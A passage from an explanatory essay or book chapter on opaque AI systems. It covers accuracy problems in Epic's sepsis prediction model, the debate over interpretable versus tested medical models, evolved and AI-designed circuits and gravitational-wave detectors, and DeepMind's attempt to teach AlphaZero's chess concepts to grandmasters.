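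Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63 (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

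A second Michigan study looked at when the model gave its warnings. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays and left out more and more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
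| Only before doctors also showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Doctors usually suspected sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria, as shown by their orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Before doctors suspected it, an alert gave no information about a patient's risk, since 4.9 percent of patients developed sepsis whether or not the model flagged them. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect how little data a hospital has early in a stay, but an early warning has to work with that data.

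Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reported that Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, suspected the model was using data that reflected doctors' own suspicions. Epic replied that other organisations using the model had published evidence of better outcomes for patients. That is possible, because a late alert can still remind a busy team to act, but it would not make the model an early warning. Like the pneumonia models, the sepsis model had learned partly from what doctors did, and its scores looked most accurate when doctors had already acted.

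### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to understand than the first version, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed that they suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it no longer depends mainly on doctors' suspicions.

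The model remains hard to use well. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one hospital had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so hospitals can't copy each other's settings. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The test at Michigan left out 30 percent of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model is unreliable.

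Wong and colleagues also counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could help create the diagnosis that made it look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals installed the model, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still relied on the old one. In a survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, only 61 percent of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients.

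### Readable models or tested ones

These cases offer some support to each side in the argument about opaque medical AI. Researchers discovered the asthma rule by reading a model, and a test at another hospital would probably have missed it. They discovered the sepsis model's weakness by testing the model. They found a problem with the X-ray networks by testing them at new hospitals, then used saliency maps and altered images to identify the cause.

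The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build readable models from the start. She opposes the usual practice of keeping an opaque model and adding a simpler one that approximates its answers. If the simple model always gave the same answers, nobody would need the opaque one. If it agrees only 90 percent of the time, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is among the other 10 percent. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model and complain that most developers don't try to build a readable one.

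The pneumonia results and a second test by Caruana and colleagues both support Rudin. The second test predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and the readable model had an AUC of 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for the best of the others. But the inputs in both tests were named facts, such as age and blood pressure. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a graph for each pixel would not help anyone, and it is much harder to build a readable model that performs as well as an unreadable one. The new sepsis model is less readable and more accurate than the old one, but that may not count against Rudin. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and retrained the model at each hospital, so the improvement may have little to do with the decision trees.

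In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that critics hold AI to a standard that medicine itself doesn't meet. Doctors often lack the causal knowledge of a disease that they would need to fully explain a recommendation, and they prescribed aspirin for decades without it. In such cases, London argues, producing a result and verifying its accuracy can matter more than explaining it.

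I think London is right about aspirin, but that argument justifies using an opaque model only if someone has measured what happens to patients when doctors act on its output. A trial of aspirin measures what happens to people who take it. A held-out test of the pneumonia networks measured how well they predicted deaths under existing care, but nobody measured what would happen to patients if a hospital acted on the predictions. Few medical models have passed a test of their effect on patients, and even the careful 2026 study of the sepsis model did not include one.

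Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief without anyone following its steps. They add an argument against explanations, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a doctor doesn't know how a diagnostic model works, and a second program offers to explain it.
2. The doctor sees a heat map or a decision tree, and has to decide whether it represents what the model did.
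3. To know this, she would need to know how the second program works.
4. That program is opaque to her too, so the explanation has only moved the problem.

This is a good argument against explanations attached to an opaque model, but Rudin rejects those explanations too. It doesn't apply to the models she recommends, because the curves that the doctor reads are the calculation itself. The doctor also doesn't always have to take an attached explanation on trust, as DeGrave's experiment with the letters shows. Durán and Jongsma also object that readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI at all. Whether they do depends on how much less accurate they are, and for the pneumonia patients there was almost no difference.

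They also deny that a reliable result is enough to decide what a doctor should do. Suppose a model correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. For the sake of safety, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Neither greater accuracy nor an explanation of the model would settle their disagreement.

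So the two sides mostly disagree about how often serious faults get past the tests hospitals can run. The asthma rule is one clear example, and there are probably others, because many models are trained on the results of past treatment. For such models, a readable design seems worth a small loss of accuracy, though it doesn't replace testing.

### What explanations do for doctors

Explanations would be valuable if they helped doctors notice when a model was wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure, using case notes and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing what had influenced the model.

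| Help given | Diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Normal model | 75.9% |
| Normal model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased models did a good deal of harm. The heat maps did not significantly reduce it, even though they often highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis. The clinicians were judging written cases, not treating patients, and most had probably had little practice with heat maps. Still, an explanation that correctly shows what the model relied on helps only if the reader recognises that the model should not have relied on it.

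People can also miss mistakes in models they can read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. The experts who caught the asthma rule had time to discuss it in a meeting, so the people who decide whether to install a medical model may be better placed to check it than a doctor in the middle of a shift.

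*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. The gain with the normal model fits this view, but it was too small to be certain of. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, finds that explanations can raise doctors' trust, which is an improvement only when the model is trustworthy, but can also lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how developers present them.

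In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the claim that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice" because it sacrifices accuracy. They argue that patients benefit from a prediction only through what doctors do with it, so preferring the most accurate opaque model could itself lead to deaths. This is a fair reason to measure patient outcomes, but experiments so far give the argument only limited support.

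### What developers have to disclose

US law gives developers a reason to explain some of their software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Programs that analyse medical images, such as X-ray readers, don't qualify.

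Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified medical-record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supply with it. These include the model's purpose, known risks, performance measures and the patients in its training data. Developers also have to describe any validation on outside data, or indicate that the information is unavailable. They don't have to publish the model's weights. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

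In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices already have to give regulators technical documentation and clinical evidence. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need an outside assessment before sale, but these duties did not yet apply in 2026. Developers will have to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also help users interpret its output.

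Rules like these would help a hospital notice that an X-ray network had learned from two mismatched collections, but they would help less with the other two faults. Even if a developer truthfully reported an AUC of 0.87 for a sepsis model, a hospital would still need to know whether the scores came before or after doctors had ordered antibiotics. For a pneumonia model, it would need to know how doctors had treated the patients in the training data, and whether anyone had tested what happens when a hospital follows the model's advice.

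## Circuits and instruments that engineers could not explain

Engineers can test a device on a bench before anyone relies on it, but hospitals can seldom do this with a model that advises on treatment. Since the 1990s, some engineers have used computer programs to search for designs and kept the ones that tested well. A few of these designs outperform the best human ones or use surprisingly few parts, although at first nobody could explain how they worked.

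### A circuit evolved on a chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, a paper for a 1996 conference, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that distinguishes between two tones, which were electrical waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz. Its output stays at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire at any time. Its cells take signals from their neighbours, combine them by a simple logical rule such as "and", and pass the result on. He used 100 cells in one corner, and a string of 1,800 bits recorded all their settings. The task would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but he provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves.

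He found the circuit with a genetic algorithm, a kind of search modelled on evolution:

1. Software creates 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loads each string onto the real chip, plays five half-second bursts of each tone, and scores the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It copies the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. It fills the other 49 places with offspring of the current strings, favouring high scorers as parents. It usually splices two parents together, and it flips about three random bits in each new string.
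5. It returns to step 2 with the new strings.

Earlier experiments had failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it. This time, the best circuit in generation 220 did little more than copy its input to its output, but after about 4,100 generations Thompson could see no fault in the output on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

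### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then traced every path to the output to find the cells that mattered, which eliminated about half of the circuit. Next, a program held cells at constant values, one after another, and undid each change that made the circuit perform worse. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

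Designers normally ignore such effects. An FPGA cell is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its voltage soon reaches one of two extremes, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. This works if they control when signals can travel around loops. Thompson's circuit has many uncontrolled loops, so its behaviour depends on the exact delays and on voltages between the extremes.

Further probing showed that when the input goes high, all activity in the circuit stops within 20 billionths of a second. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output correctly reflects how long it was high. Thompson couldn't reproduce this in a simulation or in a copy made from separate chips. His best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The unconnected cells are easier to account for. They lie on or beside wires where small delays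 matter, and changing those delays in a simulation had a similar effect.

A circuit without a clock also depends on temperature. The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C during the search, and the final circuit worked throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each of these temperatures, the output flickered for one of the two tones.

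Thompson also loaded the final population of 50 circuits onto another part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another was within 0.1 percent of perfect, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The best circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. The search had tested every candidate on one patch of silicon at roughly one temperature, so this is a distribution shift in hardware. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), another team evolved a tone detector on a modern chip, so his success did not depend on a peculiarity of the original chip model.

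### Radio chips designed from the result backwards

Chips that send and receive radio signals contain metal structures that guide, split and combine waves. An engineer usually starts from a familiar template and adjusts its dimensions. Karahan, Liu and colleagues, a Princeton group, designed these structures without templates in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024). They used inverse design, which starts with the behaviour an engineer wants and looks for a layout that produces it.

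Engineers describe the behaviour of such a structure by its scattering parameters. The parameter Sᵢⱼ(f) gives the strength and timing of the wave that leaves port i when a wave of frequency f enters port j. The layout determines these parameters, but simulating one layout is slow and there are far too many layouts to try. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or bare, has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible layouts.

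In inverse design, engineers therefore train a network on layouts whose behaviour they have already simulated, so that it can predict the behaviour of a new one almost instantly. A search program then looks for a layout x that makes the following sum small:

D(x) = Σ |Ŝ(x, f) − S*(f)|²

Here Ŝ is the network's prediction, S* is the target, and the sum covers all the frequencies and pairs of ports that matter. Many different layouts can give nearly the same behaviour, so the search may not find the simplest one. It also tends to find layouts whose performance the network overestimates, because these look best. Engineers therefore need to simulate the chosen layout properly, then build and measure it.

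Karahan and colleagues report that their method designs both single metal structures and complete broadband circuits in minutes. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group, wrote in a 2026 article that its prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. The designers made this comparison themselves, but another laboratory could measure the same quantities.

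"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the structures, as quoted in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. Engineers know the equations that govern the metal and can calculate the field at every point, but they cannot break the structures down into parts, such as splitters and filters, and so cannot say what each patch of metal is for. Thompson's circuit was more mysterious, because he could not identify the physical effect it used to measure time.

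Other groups have taken up the approach. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* (2026) reports using a trained network and a search to design three surfaces that filter or absorb radio waves, and then building them. Gruet reported in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (May 2026) that a doctoral student at the University of Southern California had developed another method for finding unfamiliar radio chip designs. Princeton University (2025) announced that it would lead a national effort to design wireless chips with AI.

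### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves, such as those from two colliding black holes, are ripples in space that stretch distances in one direction while shrinking them in another. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure this change by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two 4-kilometre arms, and comparing them when they return. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better ways to arrange the same kinds of parts.

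Ten mirrors and beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) allow more than 100 million arrangements, too many to optimise one by one. Krenn and colleagues instead simulated a grid of beamsplitters, each enclosed by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program can change the arrangement by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. The program ran 1,000 optimisations at a time, mostly starting from the better designs found so far, and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

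The researchers compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors, after optimising its settings for each target. A design that beat this version therefore needed a better arrangement, not just better settings.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity | Better designs found | Designs explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 7 | 1 |
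| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 10 | 0 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 3 | 1 |
| Aftermath of neutron star collisions | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 39 | 1 |

The paper also gives the total as 50, although these counts add up to 59. A detector with twice the range covers eight times the volume of space, so the best design for neutron stars, which is 4.1 times as sensitive on average, could yield 69 times as many observations.

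The comparison relies on simulation, which the program exploited. When the researchers checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the program produced detectors with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. Thompson had a similar problem and had to adjust his scoring so that a circuit that simply passed its input through would score zero.

Neither search used a neural network. People can understand the rules of a genetic algorithm or of Krenn's program but have trouble understanding the designs these produce, and interpretability research on neural networks would not solve that problem.

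### How physicists explained three of the designs

The physicists first simplified the design with software, which set each mirror to its most or least transparent value and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. The software also removed unnecessary distances between parts. The physicists then simplified the design further by hand, for example by replacing a group of mirrors that only delayed the light with a single mirror, and optimised what was left.

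Most of the designs the researchers examined shared an unusual L-shaped layout. LIGO splits one laser beam between its arms, but in this layout two lasers feed the arms from their far ends. When the researchers replaced this layout with Voyager's in the general-purpose design, the response to gravitational waves stayed the same, so the two layouts served the same purpose. They traced the unusual layout to an earlier proposal by Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders.

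The supernova design adds a pair of 10-gram mirrors 17 metres apart. Light pushes on a mirror, and the amount of light trapped between two mirrors depends on their exact distance, so the push changes as the mirrors move, much like the force of a spring. The physicists suspected that this "optical spring" was amplifying the signal. They tested this by making the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, so light could no longer move them. The signal was about a thousand times stronger when the mirrors could move, while the noise was only slightly higher. Physicists already knew about optical springs, but the design uses one in a new way.

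The third design, for observing neutron stars, was the least intuitive. Krenn and colleagues made it simple enough to explain, which halved its sensitivity. The other designs are in a public collection for other physicists to study.

### What measurement settles and what engineers still need

Engineers can test whether a particular device meets its specification without knowing how the device works, as long as the specification states the inputs, the required outputs and the operating conditions. Thompson's circuit met its specification on the original part of the chip, at the original temperature. But engineers are usually also responsible for how the device works in other conditions, and for other copies and later versions of it.

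Tolerances are the most immediate difficulty, because no two copies of a design are identical. If 20 copies pass, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 14 percent of all copies are faulty. A manufacturer can test every unit before selling it, but not at every temperature and age. A good simulator helps a great deal. Krenn and colleagues changed each part of their three explained designs by 1 percent and by 0.1 percent, then retuned the lasers and other adjustable parts. Retuning recovered most of the lost sensitivity, and they could see which parts would need careful manufacture. They could have done the same without understanding the designs. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* (2026) claims that devices from its inverse-design method perform well despite small manufacturing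 variations.

But a simulator can only test for problems that somebody has put into it. The search for detectors had mostly left out thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings. When the physicists calculated it for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short distances between mirrors. They knew that a wider beam averages out more of the jitter and that longer distances allow wider beams, so they raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings to deliver its full benefit.

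Repair normally requires a diagnosis, which is hard if nobody knows what each part does. Reconfigurable chips can be repaired without one. NASA's *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* describes a controller that detects when a circuit has degraded and evolves a replacement from the same components. Thompson did something similar when he ran evolution for another 100 generations on new cells. This works only if trying a new configuration is easy and harmless, so it wouldn't suit a kilometre-scale detector.

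Engineers also don't need to understand a circuit to change its frequency band, because the Princeton method can produce a new layout in minutes. But understanding a design allows changes that the search could not make. The L-shaped detectors need two lasers locked together with extreme precision, which may be beyond present technology. Because the physicists knew what the two beams were for, they could suggest splitting a single laser near the corner and steering the halves into the arms.

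Certification depends most on understanding, because it requires evidence about years of use that nobody has observed. Manufacturers often speed up ageing by running chips hot. For a failure process with activation energy E, the usual estimate of the speed-up between temperatures T₁ and T₂ is

exp[(E / k) · (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant and temperatures are in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125°C stand in for about nine years at 55°C. The value of E depends on the process, so the engineer has to know what is wearing out. A NASA document on programmable chips accordingly lists separate tests for several known processes, including electromigration, in which current gradually moves the metal of a wire.

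Aging is probably manageable for the Princeton chips, since engineers know how the materials age and can calculate where the current flows. Thompson's circuit depends on an unidentified effect, so nobody knows how age changes it. Even so, partial understanding of the circuit answered one question about its reliability. Some circuits with loops run normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which no short test would detect. Such a fault has little chance to develop in Thompson's circuit, because all activity stops each time the input goes high.

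### Krenn's standard for physics

Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this completely unacceptable, even if the solutions work, because he thinks the purpose of physics is to understand everything from first principles. His remarks appear in an excerpt from Grace Huckins's *The Prediction Revolution* (2026), which 72news.ru summarised.

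Krenn's standard seems too strong for instruments. Physicists could calibrate an unexplained detector by moving its mirrors by known amounts, and then use it to understand supernovae better, even if they understood the detector no better than before. The standard fits better when the unexplained solution is itself meant to be physics, such as a new law.

He does not think the situation is hopeless. He proposes developing tools that break a baffling solution into manageable pieces, and thinks neural networks might do this. His detector project is some evidence that this approach can work, though conditions were favourable because the program built its designs from mirrors, lasers and beamsplitters that physicists already understood, and most of these could be removed without much loss.

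Thompson's work gives a reason to doubt that every solution can be divided so neatly into parts. Human engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect each other, because otherwise they could not design it. An evolutionary search needs no such restriction, and Thompson's produced a circuit in which even unconnected cells matter. If a solution has no separable parts, people might still learn some of the ideas behind it, just as researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts taken from a machine.

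## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess far better than any person and learned the game without seeing any human games. Whereas Krenn's physicists had explained finished designs by taking them apart, Been Kim and her colleagues at DeepMind looked inside AlphaZero's network for the ideas behind its moves. They then tried to teach some of those ideas to four of the world's best players.

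### How AlphaZero learns chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which Wong and colleagues used to cut up antibiotic molecules. In chess it explores promising moves, the likely replies and so on. The program learns in a loop:

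1. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random.
2. The program plays against itself, searching before every move.
3. Software adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimates move towards the actual results.
4. The program plays new games with the improved network, and the loop repeats.

People give AlphaZero only the rules of chess. Nothing in training rewards the network for using ideas from chess books, such as keeping the king safe, but it seems to acquire many of them anyway. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human concepts could be accurately predicted from the network's internal activity.

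But the match is incomplete, at least in similar systems. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may still contain these concepts in a form that the test could not detect.

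### A concept as a direction

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), with Kim as senior author, describe the teaching experiment in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it.

When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, z. In layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers searched, the list has 16,384 entries. The researchers represent a concept as another list of the same length, v, which is a direction in the space of all such lists. To measure how strongly a concept is present in a position, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, giving v · z. This method can miss concepts that the network doesn't store as a single direction.

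They found these directions without any human labels, by using the search. For each starting position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates as worse. If the preferred line works because of some idea, that idea should be more strongly present along it. They therefore looked for the v that solves this problem:

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

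z⁺(t) comes from the position reached after t moves of the better line, and z⁻(t) from the matching position in the worse one. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. As printed, the condition also holds if every entry of v is zero, so a working version has to require some gap between the two sides. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

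Suppose a layer had only three entries, with the values (4, 2, 8) on the better line and (2, 2, 6) on a worse one. The first and third entries would separate the two lines equally well. If a second worse line gave (1, 2, 9), the third entry would no longer work, because it is higher on that line than on the better one, but the first still would. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each good line with several worse ones. They solved a separate problem for each concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features at once.

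They also chose the starting positions using two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. The versions' chess ratings differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the other. The researchers kept positions where the two versions chose different moves, since these probably require something the network learned late.

### Filtering for what is teachable and new

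Most of the directions found in this way are useless, because they describe something players already know or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first removed those that they couldn't teach to a weaker network. For each direction, they collected "prototypes", positions in which it separates the best line from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest.

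After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student networks did as well on a concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play. They also learned more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. This suggests that the prototypes improved the students' chess in general as well as teaching them one particular concept.

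The second filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and on positions from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k directions of either kind:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

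Some grandmasters may already know a concept even if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. They may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games because opponents avoid it. The overall difference between the two sets of games was also small. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human positions 7,857, about 5 percent fewer.

### Testing the grandmasters

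The four players had all held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and different players received different concepts. The study had three stages, each with four puzzles per concept. Players first tried to find the best move in each puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and never told the players what any concept was.

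| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which doesn't match its own counts.) Together, the players went from 25 to 47 percent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

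One puzzle shows the kind of difficulty the grandmasters faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, lets a black pawn chase it away, and retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour exposes Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, despite trading nine points of material for six by the usual count. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

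In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. A grandmaster called this plan "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

### Skill without a stated principle

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and the results support no more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be overwhelming evidence that the players improved. But if scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, the usual calculation across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

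It is harder to say why the grandmasters improved, because unlike the student networks, they had no comparison group trained on random positions. After studying strange sacrifices, they may simply have started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves routinely. A second group that studied equally surprising positions unrelated to the test concepts could have shown whether this explains the improvement.

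The scoring also treats AlphaZero's move as correct by definition. This is usually safe in chess, because AlphaZero is very strong, but a player who had learned one of its mistakes would have scored a point for repeating it.

The concepts also remain unnamed. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the two puzzles as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which could describe a lot of good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. To learn more, they mapped how the concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The links partly characterize the concept, but a player couldn't use them to decide when to give up a queen.

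The grandmasters' comments suggest that they partly understood AlphaZero's plans. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises the book excerpt where Krenn gave his standard for physics, notes that it is hard to tell how fully they understood them. Individual lines of play were fairly easy to understand because a strong player could follow them move by move, but nobody could state the general principle.

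Kim came to this approach after showing in 2018 that popular methods of interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked. According to 72news.ru, she then gave up trying to describe a whole network and tried to pass on at least some of what it had learned. She borrowed the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from educational theory, meaning what learners can't yet do alone but can do with help. She hoped the new concepts would fall within this zone for the best players.

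She is cautious about extending this to science, which she says has no obvious counterpart to chess puzzles. She also says that scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with solving problems by a method they can't explain to colleagues. Suppose a chemist studied a thousand of a network's predictions and became better at guessing which molecules kill bacteria. The chemist's laboratory would waste fewer experiments, but another laboratory could not learn the skill from her papers. The knot theorem is a better model for science, because the mathematicians produced a statement that anyone could check and use.

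### How Go players changed

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for longer, and without an experimenter to choose the lessons. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had first learned from 30 million positions in games by strong players, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, but it also played moves that people rarely would. It estimated that only one person in 10,000 would have played its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. A successor that learned without any human games beat the version that played Lee 100–0 after three days of training.

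In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it rated best. If these were 52 and 55 percent, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The quality of players' choices changed little for decades, then improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared.

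Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these novel moves became associated with better play. Copying openings from a program could explain part of the improvement, since the program that graded the moves would rate them highly. Copying explains the novelty less completely, because a copied move is new only the first time somebody plays it, though a player could prepare many new moves at home with a program's help.

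The study had no comparable group of professionals without the programs, so it can't prove that the programs caused the change, but the timing makes it likely. The study also suggests that the grandmasters might have learned more under better conditions. They had limited time and saw fixed lines of play, while a Go player can spend years trying moves against a program and seeing how it responds. Schut and colleagues recommend adding this kind of interaction to future experiments.

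### A strategy that beat a superhuman program

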